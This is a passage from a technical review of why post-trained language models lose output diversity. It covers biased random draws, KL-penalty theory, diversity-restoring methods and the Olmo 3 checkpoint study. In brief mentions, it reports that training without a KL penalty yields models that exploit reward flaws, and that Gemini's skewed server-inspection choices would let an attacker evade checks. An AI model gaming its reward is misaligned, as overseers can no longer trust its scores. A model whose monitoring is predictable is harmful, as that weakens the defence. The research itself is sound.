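The base and tuned models received different prompts, which weakens the comparison. The base models saw three example questions and answers first, because they don't reliably follow bare instructions, while the tuned models received the request as an ordinary chat message. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues used the same prompt throughout. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version to get the total change from tuning, then added different fractions of that change to the base model.

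| Fraction of the tuning update applied | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to SFT: mean TV | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to instruction-tuned: mean TV | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The error grew with the size of the update, and it kept growing when the update was larger than the released model's. The probability of the most likely answer also rose, from 0.59 to 0.95 for Qwen, so larger updates concentrated the distribution. With the prompt held fixed, Qwen's error still more than doubled between the base model and the full update. Most of the original difference therefore came from the weights, and the rest from the prompts.

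*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) extended the comparison to 15 pairs of open models and calculated the probability of every possible answer instead of counting samples. For a random integer from 1 to 30, all 15 tuned models were further from uniform than their base versions. SmolLM2 1.7B changed least, with its TV rising from 0.145 to 0.260. Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum possible, and gave 17 a probability of nearly 100%. Cutting off unlikely tokens with top-p sampling typically added only 0.035 to the TV, so the concentration was already in the distributions the networks computed.

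The base model's most likely number didn't predict the tuned model's. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 the highest probability, at 18%, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99% and almost never produced 17. janus had noticed the same kind of change in 2022. The tuned models almost never produced the first or last number in a range, and unlike the base models, they avoided multiples of ten. Ansari suggests that human habits in the post-training data might be the reason for these patterns, but did not test this.

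### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Jang and colleagues tried seven changes to the prompt to make GPT-4o's individual draws more varied. The changes included telling the model how biased its earlier answers had been, naming the problem, showing it 20 example draws, and asking it to reason step by step. The mean TV over the five targets was 0.52 with the plain request and never fell below 0.43.

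One of these prompts told GPT-4o to choose a random number u between 0 and 1 and then convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, any u below 0.7 meant A. The model converted u correctly in all 200 calls, but it failed to choose u randomly. Its values ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. On two of the five-option targets, its answer usually didn't follow from the u it had written. When Gu and colleagues put a truly random number in the prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters converted it well enough to pass tests for both random digits and draws from a bell curve.

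GPT-4o did much better when a single call asked for the whole distribution. Mean TV fell to 0.03, whether the model wrote out the probabilities or a list of 20 draws. Jang and colleagues describe this difference as a split between what a model "knows" and what it "does". The result is less impressive on these targets because the prompt stated the percentages and the model only had to repeat them.

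The lists weren't random either. GPT-4o put the items in nearly the same order every time, and its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. The original failure returned when the researchers asked for a list of only one item. The model was arranging items to match the requested proportions, so its lists are useful only when the totals matter and the draws don't need to be unpredictable.

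### A test on opinion polls

Real opinion polls are a better test of knowledge because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, each with five ordered answer options, and used GPT-4o to estimate the results in two ways. In the first, they described 100 imaginary respondents by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked the model to answer each question once as each of them. The average TV from the real results was 0.46. In the second, they asked the model for the distribution of answers in the whole population, using one call per question, and the average TV was 0.22.

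In a smaller test, the model answered the same question as the same imaginary respondent 50 times. In 57 of 100 such cases, all 50 answers were the same. Each description stands for many people, and people of the same age, income and party disagree. An answer that never varies leaves out that disagreement, though a single real person might be just as consistent.

The researchers also checked whether they had imagined the wrong respondents by replacing the imagined respondents with descriptions of people who had answered each survey. The TV was 0.48, no better than before. Asking for the distribution also helped where the model knew the population less well. On the 25 questions where the distributions it described were least accurate, their average TV was 0.34, still better than the 0.49 from individual answers.

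A TV of 0.22 is a substantial error. Pew publishes its results, so GPT-4o may have been recalling some of them from its training text, and its descriptions could be less accurate for a population that nobody has surveyed. Asking for a distribution also doesn't help a researcher who needs a separate answer from each simulated person. For that purpose, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the respondent's description from call to call, which reduced the TV from 0.46 to 0.36. On a subset of the questions, varying only spaces, punctuation and opening words reduced it by about an eighth as much.

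### Newer and larger models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and none of the paired comparisons covers a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues also ran some of their tests on newer commercial models. Asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91% of calls. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. GPT-5.4's average TV over the five target distributions was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.52 for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 is still biased, but it doesn't fit the study's general claim that instruction-tuned models collapse to a single output.

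Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, also found bias in recent models. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for draws from 15 distributions. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15. A test on 1,000 draws can detect fairly small errors, so the failures alone don't show how bad the draws were. But on a 70/30 choice, eight of the 11 models had errors of about 0.3, which is what a model would get by always giving the more likely answer.

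Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect. The prompt told the models to choose each server equally often so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. If a model did this, an attacker who always targeted the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never inspected one of the servers, so this attacker would have succeeded 99.9% of the time.

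The size of the bias can depend on how the prompt is written. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-K2.5's random integers from −10 to 10 were nearly uniform when the prompt was in English and collapsed completely when it was in Chinese. A single prompt is therefore a poor basis for ranking models. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found that the choices of newer reasoning models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, often depended on incidental details in the prompt, such as an ID number. When the prompt supplied a random number, the models' choices closely followed it.

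Users of some recent models can't raise the temperature. OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models don't let users set it, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), and Claude Opus 5 rejects the setting, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). Outside researchers also can't measure how much of the leading commercial models' remaining bias comes from post-training, because those models have no public base versions.

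## Why the training objective can favour a single answer

A model may settle on one answer because reinforcement learning went wrong, or because the objective rewards that answer most. The usual objectives are simple enough to solve by hand, so we can work out what a perfectly trained model would do and compare it with real models.

### The reward and the KL penalty

With no KL penalty, a model maximises its average reward by giving the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse". Better exploration wouldn't prevent it, because the optimum would be the same even if training sampled every possible text equally often. They argue that the full distribution is useful even in translation, where one best answer might seem enough, because it shows how uncertain the model is. The model's single most probable output is also often poor, so methods that draw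 on the whole distribution can do better.

RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(model‖reference)

The weight β sets how much extra reward justifies a given move. Written out, the objective is a sum over answers y, each with reward r(y):

Σ model(y) × [r(y) − β ln(model(y) / reference(y))]

Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

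−β Σ model(y) × ln[model(y) / (reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the terms reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) added up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

target(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then β ln Z − β KL(model‖target). Training can't change Z, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is the target. DPO is built on the same formula.

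Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and the target is the posterior. On this reading, the penalty preserves variety because every answer the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability. This reading also separates the problem of choosing a bad target from that of failing to reach a good one. They concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on how to choose settings such as β.

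How strongly the optimal model favours one answer depends on β, as the earlier 70/30 question shows. Suppose the reference model answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, and an answer earns one point if it matches that of a randomly chosen person. The expected reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so the optimal model's odds of answering A rather than B are (0.7/0.3) × exp(0.4/β). At β = 1, it answers A 78% of the time, and at β = 0.1, 99.2% of the time. At β = 0.01, the probability of B is still not zero, but the model would give it only about once in 5 × 10¹⁷ answers.

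### Small differences in reward

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings ask for this kind of concentration. They compare two answers at a time, so that Z cancels:

ln(odds in target) = ln(odds in reference) + (difference in reward)/β

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one scores 0.1 higher, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, they are about 10⁴³ to 1. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so with a small β even a trivial difference puts nearly all the probability on one answer.

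When one answer has the higher reward and another is likelier under the reference model, β determines which one the trained model favours. In one simulation, two good answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the lower-reward answer was about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model. The formula predicts equal probabilities at β = 0.25/1.9, or 0.132, and the trained model switched its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

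The result is different when rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers in most RLVR. The reward term cancels, so the odds between two correct answers stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 20%, and a wrong answer 50%. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of the wrong answer also approaches zero, while the probabilities of A and B approach 60% and 40%. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the "filtered model", meaning the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up in proportion.

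GX-Chen and colleagues also count equal rewards as a cause of collapse, because the optimum never raises a rare correct answer's probability relative to a common one's. This use of "collapse" is too broad. If the reference model makes one correct answer much more likely than another, the optimum keeps that imbalance but doesn't increase it. In the example, B's probability rises from 20% to 40%.

Accuracy also doesn't require a very small β when the reward is 1 or 0. Dymetman calculates that if a model starts out right 10% of the time, β = 0.23 gives a target that is right 90% of the time. If the model starts out right half the time, β = 0.45 is enough.

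### The dispute over reverse and forward KL

Many researchers think models favour a single answer because of the direction of the KL divergence used in training. Training minimises the reverse divergence, KL(model‖target), which penalises a model only lightly for never giving some of the good answers. They call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and argue that forward KL, KL(target‖model), would make the model cover every good answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) take this view of GRPO, the common form of RLVR that compares answers within a group, in *Beyond Mode Collapse*.

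GX-Chen and colleagues object that the intuition comes from models too simple to match their target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. In that case, reverse KL picks one peak and forward KL spreads over both. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly will do so with either form of KL, so if the target has one peak, forward KL also leads to one peak.

"Using forward KL" can also mean replacing the penalty with β × KL(reference‖model), which changes the target. The optimum becomes

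target(y) = β × reference(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards still preserve the reference odds. Unequal rewards still favour the better answer, but less extremely. The table applies both formulas to two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and differ by 0.1 in reward.

| β | Probability of the weaker answer, reverse-KL penalty | Probability of the weaker answer, forward-KL penalty |
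|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | about 1 in 10⁴³ | 0.5% |

Forward KL therefore doesn't solve the problem at small β, because the model still gives the better answer 99.5% of the time. But the other answer, at 0.5%, would turn up in a few hundred samples, whereas the reverse KL penalty makes it practically impossible.

DMPO, the method Li and colleagues propose, doesn't settle the argument. They describe it as an approximation of forward KL, but for numerical stability its loss is a squared error, which has no forward or reverse direction. The loss compares the weight the model gives each answer in a sampled group with a new target that depends only on reward, so equally good answers get equal weight. DMPO therefore changes the target, as GX-Chen and colleagues recommend, as well as the measure of distance. It did beat GRPO on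 hard optimisation problems such as route planning, scoring 43.9% against 40.1% on a measure of solution quality, and 43.1% against 38.4% when the problems included images.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) reports a cleaner test, which kept the filtered model as the target and varied only the divergence. The task was to write proofs that the proof checker Lean could verify. Models trained with divergences close to forward KL solved more theorems when given 256 attempts at each, while those trained with divergences close to reverse KL were right more often on a single attempt. The direction of the KL divergence therefore matters for real models, presumably because they don't match their targets exactly.

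Dymetman explains that no standard language model can exactly represent some filtered models, even when the rule for a correct answer is simple. His example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as valid if the first and last tokens match. The trained model predicts each token from only the previous one, so it can't use the first token to predict the third. With the usual penalty at β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. Its total variation distance from the filtered model ended near 0.67, although a model of the same kind could reach about 0.37.

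The model that minimises forward KL in this example keeps its variety, but its output is valid only 39% of the time, barely more than the 35% it started with. Reverse KL can't fully explain the collapse onto 000. A model that always starts and ends with 0 but varies the middle token would produce three sequences, all valid. Spreading probability over them lowers the KL penalty, so this model scores better on the objective than one that produces 000 every time. The last step of the collapse must therefore come from the path that training took.

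According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening or removing the KL penalty can widen the range of correct answers but often makes training unstable. This instability leads to models that exploit flaws in the reward or do worse on a single attempt.

### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the target itself is varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes all the answers in a batch that score above a threshold and picks the one the reference model finds most likely as the anchor, z. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

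r(z) + β × [ln reference(z) − ln reference(y)]

The rarer an answer is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. When this reward is put into the formula for the target, reference(y) cancels, so every good answer has the same probability as the anchor. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards.

In the first test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Under ordinary training, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format.

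They also trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer creative questions, using a learned reward model. The table gives the results on a separate set of questions, where a different reward model scored quality. RLOO is another standard reinforcement learning method.

| Training | Quality | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
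| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA improved the quality of answers and the variety of their wording, but it didn't restore the starting model's variety of meaning. The experiment is also a weak test of whether MARA can prevent collapse, because ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct answers. In a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules than the standard method at one threshold (6,834 against 6,569), but they fell into fewer structural groups (59 against 67).

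Users don't always want equal shares. If A and B both pass the threshold on the 70/30 question, MARA's target is 50/50, which is more diverse than the population's answers but less faithful to them.

### Narrowing among equally good answers

In the test with 1 and 2, both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum should have kept the starting model's odds between them. Yet in nearly every ordinary run, across a range of values of β, the model stopped producing one of the two. The optimum doesn't explain this, so the cause must be in the training process.

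One reason is that the objective does little to preserve the original odds between correct answers. Some developers train with no KL penalty, and Dymetman points out that a reward of 1 or 0 then has infinitely many optima. Always giving A, always giving B and every mixture of the two earn the same perfect score. A KL penalty favours the filtered model, which keeps the original odds, but a small penalty favours it only slightly. In the 30/20/50 example, the penalty is 0.69β for the filtered model and 1.20β for always answering A. At β = 0.001 the difference is about 0.0005 points, compared with 1 point for a correct answer.

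Training also pushes the model away from the reference odds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified model with one adjustable score per answer. If p is an answer's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, then the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate

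p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

When two answers earn equal rewards, their advantages are equal, but the more common answer still gets the larger update because the model samples it more often. This widens the gap between their probabilities, which makes the next update more unequal.

In the 30/20/50 example, under these dynamics and with no KL penalty, the model gives A 82% of the time and B 17% by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. The filtered model would give them 59% and 40% of the time. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.1%, the split is 93% to 7%. The drift slows as errors disappear, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages shrink, but in this simplified model it never stops.

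A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference odds, and a large enough β will stop the drift towards a single answer. Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable, with or without KL regularisation, therefore goes too far, since their equation describes only the effect of average reward. Dymetman's experiments support the wider point that the result depends on the path training takes. His three-token model still collapsed when trained at small β, even when it could see the whole sequence and so represent the filtered model exactly. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

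Updates from one prompt can also make a model more confident on others. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, divides each update into two parts. One part depends on how similar the network's internal representations of two texts are. These representations tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (1 means the same direction). If no two representations point in opposing directions, this part of a rewarded update boosts the token the model just sampled more than any other token, in every context. The model samples the tokens it already favours, so its distribution sharpens. The other part of the update is more sensitive to context, so the result describes a tendency and not the whole effect of training.

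Sinha and colleagues propose a remedy called inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the sampled group. If a group of 16 correct answers contains 12 As and 4 Bs, each A receives a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each B receives 1/0.25, or 4. The rewards for each answer then total 16, so the more common answer no longer gets a larger update. In their simplified model, this makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 end up at 53% and 47%, without the exponential magnification that a small β causes.

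They tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark where several hypotheses fit the same evidence, and measured the share of valid hypotheses each trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental results | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 10% | 61% |

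These gains are much larger than MARA's, but the tasks suit the method. Each task has a finite list of valid hypotheses, so a program can count how often each hypothesis appears. Two essays or proofs are rarely identical, so someone would have to decide which ones count as the same answer. The frequency estimates also depend on group size. On the causal task, the model found only 18% of the valid hypotheses with groups of four, barely better than with plain GRPO.

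### Raters who prefer familiar text

In RLHF, equally good answers may not get equal rewards. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. It cites psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure and find easily processed statements more believable. Other explanations for why models favour a single answer involve the algorithm or a poor reward model, but this one applies even if the reward model captures raters' preferences perfectly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effect persists as preference datasets grow.

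To model the bias, Zhang and colleagues use the log-probability of an answer under a base model as a measure of how typical it is:

reward = true quality + α × ln reference(y)

A positive α means that raters favour typical text beyond what its quality justifies. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

target(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(true quality/β) × exp((α/β) × ln reference(y))

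The last factor is the reference probability raised to the power α/β. Combined with the first factor, it gives

target(y) ∝ reference(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Among answers of equal quality, the target is therefore the reference distribution raised to a power greater than 1. Suppose three equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If α is four times β, the power is 5 and the probabilities become about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. A power of 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole answers instead of single tokens.

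To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the more typical one tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B's base model to measure typicality, and 0.65 using GLM 4.5's. However, a more predictable answer may also be clearer than an equally correct alternative, in which case some of the measured bias is a reasonable preference.

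These figures also can't go straight into the formula, so the data support the direction of the effect better than its size. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 is equivalent to an α of 0.57/200, or about 0.003. If the rewards are on the same scale as the ratings, the power at β = 0.1 is then only 1.03, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 is used directly. At β = 0.001, the corrected power rises to about 3.9.

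Typicality bias can't explain the collapse in the test with 1 and 2, where an automatic check rather than a human rater set the reward. It also can't explain a change in which answer is most likely, because raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 keeps them in the same order. Something else must have changed the random number that Qwen3 1.7B gave most often in Ansari's tests.

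## Where diversity is lost: the Olmo 3 checkpoints

The formulas for the optimum describe a perfectly trained model. To find which stage narrows a real model's answers, researchers have to measure the model after each one. In an early comparison of this kind, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2023) trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, once with SFT alone and once with SFT followed by RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each model at a temperature of 1.

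The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, so RLHF seems to have pushed the model towards one style whatever the post was about. But GPT-4, standing in for human raters, rated the RLHF model's summaries higher than the SFT model's, even on news articles, which neither model had trained on. In a separate instruction-following test, the RLHF model held up much better than the SFT model on multi-step requests, the ones least like the training data.

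The loss of diversity was less general than the gain in quality. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between the instruction-following models, although they suspected their measures worked poorly on long answers. In their experiments, a heavier KL penalty reduced diversity further, although in theory it should pull the model back towards the more varied SFT model.

They compared RLHF with SFT but not with the base model, so they couldn't tell how much diversity SFT had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that later studies traced the loss to different stages. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) traced the narrowing of creative writing to the reward step, while other studies traced the narrowing of stories to DPO and of reasoning to SFT.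 These studies used different training data, so their disagreement could come from the data as easily as from the methods.

### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, whose training data and checkpoints are both public. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model:

- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. It went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, which gives three checkpoints.
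- Instruct answers directly. It went through the same three stages with different data.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies RLVR straight to the base model. Its six versions earned rewards for different things, such as correct mathematics or working code.

Each model answered prompts from 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions on contested topics. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers.

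### Measuring variety

Their main measure, semantic diversity, uses a separate network to turn each answer into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors with a cosine similarity close to 1. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers to a prompt.

Suppose a model explains three times why a picnic didn't happen: "Rain fell all day", "It was wet from dawn to dusk" and "The host caught a cold". If the two rain answers have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the third, the distances are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, and semantic diversity is 0.5. If the third answer were instead "A downpour never let up" and all three similarities were 0.9, semantic diversity would fall to 0.1.

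The lexical measure counts the different sequences of one to five tokens in the answers, adjusted for length. No word appears twice in either set of picnic answers, so lexical diversity stays the same while semantic diversity drops by four fifths.

The Vendi Score converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers, which falls from 2.1 to 1.3 in the picnic example. It uses the same vectors as semantic diversity, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence. The logical measure uses a classifier to detect whether one answer implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications.

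### Losses at each stage

The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct both went through SFT, so the method alone can't explain why Think lost 62 points and Instruct lost 38. Karouzos and colleagues point to the breadth of the data. Think's SFT used about 2.3 million worked examples written by only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A model trained to imitate two similar teachers should produce outputs that vary about as little as theirs. *Annotations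 Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) offers a similar explanation, that SFT pulls models towards fine-tuning data with much lower entropy than the pre-training data.

The −38 for Instruct is the net change from the base model after two rounds of SFT, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model. The first round lowered diversity by 62 points, and the second restored 24 of them. Since SFT both reduced and increased diversity, this result strengthens the case that the method itself isn't to blame. But it weakens the case that broader data preserves diversity, because retraining a narrow model on almost any different data might make it more diverse. The two datasets also differed in more than their number of teachers, since Instruct's examples left out the reasoning and added calls to software tools. A cleaner test would keep the prompts and the starting model fixed and change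 only the number of teachers.

DPO removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Think having already narrowed, so that its preferred and rejected answers were much alike and gave DPO little contrast to learn from. Think did have less diversity left to lose, but that can't be the whole reason, because DPO removed only about 11% of what remained, compared with about 37% for Instruct. The preference data also differed, since Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

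Diversity also changed sharply on some individual tasks, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, DPO restored 21 points of Instruct's diversity and reinforcement learning then removed 37. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts a short program's output, DPO removed 63 points.

RL-Zero's 93% suggests that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model much, which fits the theoretical result that equal rewards leave the odds between correct answers unchanged. But most of the RL-Zero models had also improved little. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on one attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The clearest exception, a version trained longer on code, solved about two thirds of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Its answers there were as varied as the base model's, with a semantic diversity of 0.44 against 0.41, but its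 correct programs were less varied, at 0.07 against 0.12.

### Varied wording, similar meaning

Averaged over the tasks, semantic diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of different answers among the 16 fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On GSM8K, the effective number for Think was 1.3.

Lexical diversity often moved the other way, rising on ten of the 15 tasks between the base model and the finished Think model. The largest contrast was in stories, where lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the base model's low lexical score comes from the sampling settings, since it scored 0.36 at the settings its developers recommend. Still, judged by lexical diversity alone, the stories would have seemed more varied after post-training.

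On contested topics, Think's answers became similar in content but still contradicted one another. On PRISM, a set of questions about values and disputed issues, Think lost 78% of the base model's semantic diversity, but its logical score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. Instruct's fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different points of view or inconsistency.

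### Answering without reasoning

To test whether Think's written reasoning was making all 16 answers similar, Karouzos and colleagues put an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, which made the Think models answer directly. Accuracy fell by about 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems, but on most tasks the answers became little or no more varied. On GSM8K, the finished model's semantic diversity rose only from 0.051 to 0.052. The researchers conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that switching off the reasoning can't undo it.

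Their results support this for mathematics, code and contested questions. Summaries are an exception, despite the paper's statement that diversity recovered on no task. Without reasoning, the semantic diversity of Think's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The diversity of its summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles rose from 0.09 to 0.22, but these summaries also became much worse. A judge model preferred 98% of them to the reference summaries when Think reasoned, and only 50% when it didn't. Some of the regained diversity probably came from mistakes.

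The experiment also compared only the final answers, so Think's lines of reasoning may vary more than its conclusions do.

### Removed errors and genuine narrowing

Some of the lost diversity is an improvement, because there are many ways to be wrong, and a model that stops making mistakes will usually give less varied answers. For example, if half of a base model's answers to a problem are different errors and post-training removes them, measured diversity falls but nothing useful is lost.

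To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues calculated semantic diversity twice on tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 answers and once for the correct ones only. If diversity among the correct answers falls too, that part of the loss is genuine narrowing:

share of genuine narrowing = fall among correct answers / fall among all answers

The table shows the results of applying this formula to the average scores of the base model and the finished Instruct model, alongside the shares that Karouzos and colleagues report. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as limits on format, and MBPP is a set of basic Python problems.

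| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers only | Genuine share from these averages | Genuine share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% across three mathematics tasks |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

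The range makes sense given the tasks. An IFEval answer can be about almost anything as long as it meets the constraint, so a base model's correct answers vary nearly as much as its wrong ones. HumanEval solutions are short functions, which leave less room for variation, and most of the base model's variety there came from programs that failed.

The MBPP result is uncertain. The reported share of 38% would mean that most of the lost diversity consisted of errors, but the average scores imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. A second measure, the share of structural parts that two programs don't have in common, also suggests substantial narrowing. Among correct MBPP programs, this share fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and fell only to 0.53 in Think.

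The method may understate narrowing. It needs at least two correct answers to a problem, so the weaker base model's score comes mainly from problems that are easy for it. If those problems have fewer distinct solutions, the base model's correct answers look less varied than they would on the full set.

Karouzos and colleagues also argue that diversity among correct answers makes repeated sampling more useful. Voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had little room to improve, so they also compared two models that were each right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. The one with more varied correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. But voting treats all correct final answers as the same, however the model reached them. It helps when the wrong answers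 differ from one another, so the variety that helped here was probably in the wrong answers.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Stories have no correct answer, so this way of separating errors from alternatives doesn't apply. Karouzos and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 mini compare the post-trained models' stories with the base model's. It chose the finished Think and Instruct models' stories in over 97% of comparisons. But the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6, and the researchers describe the stories as better but formulaic in their variation. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety, but GPT-4.1 mini chose their stories only about half the time.

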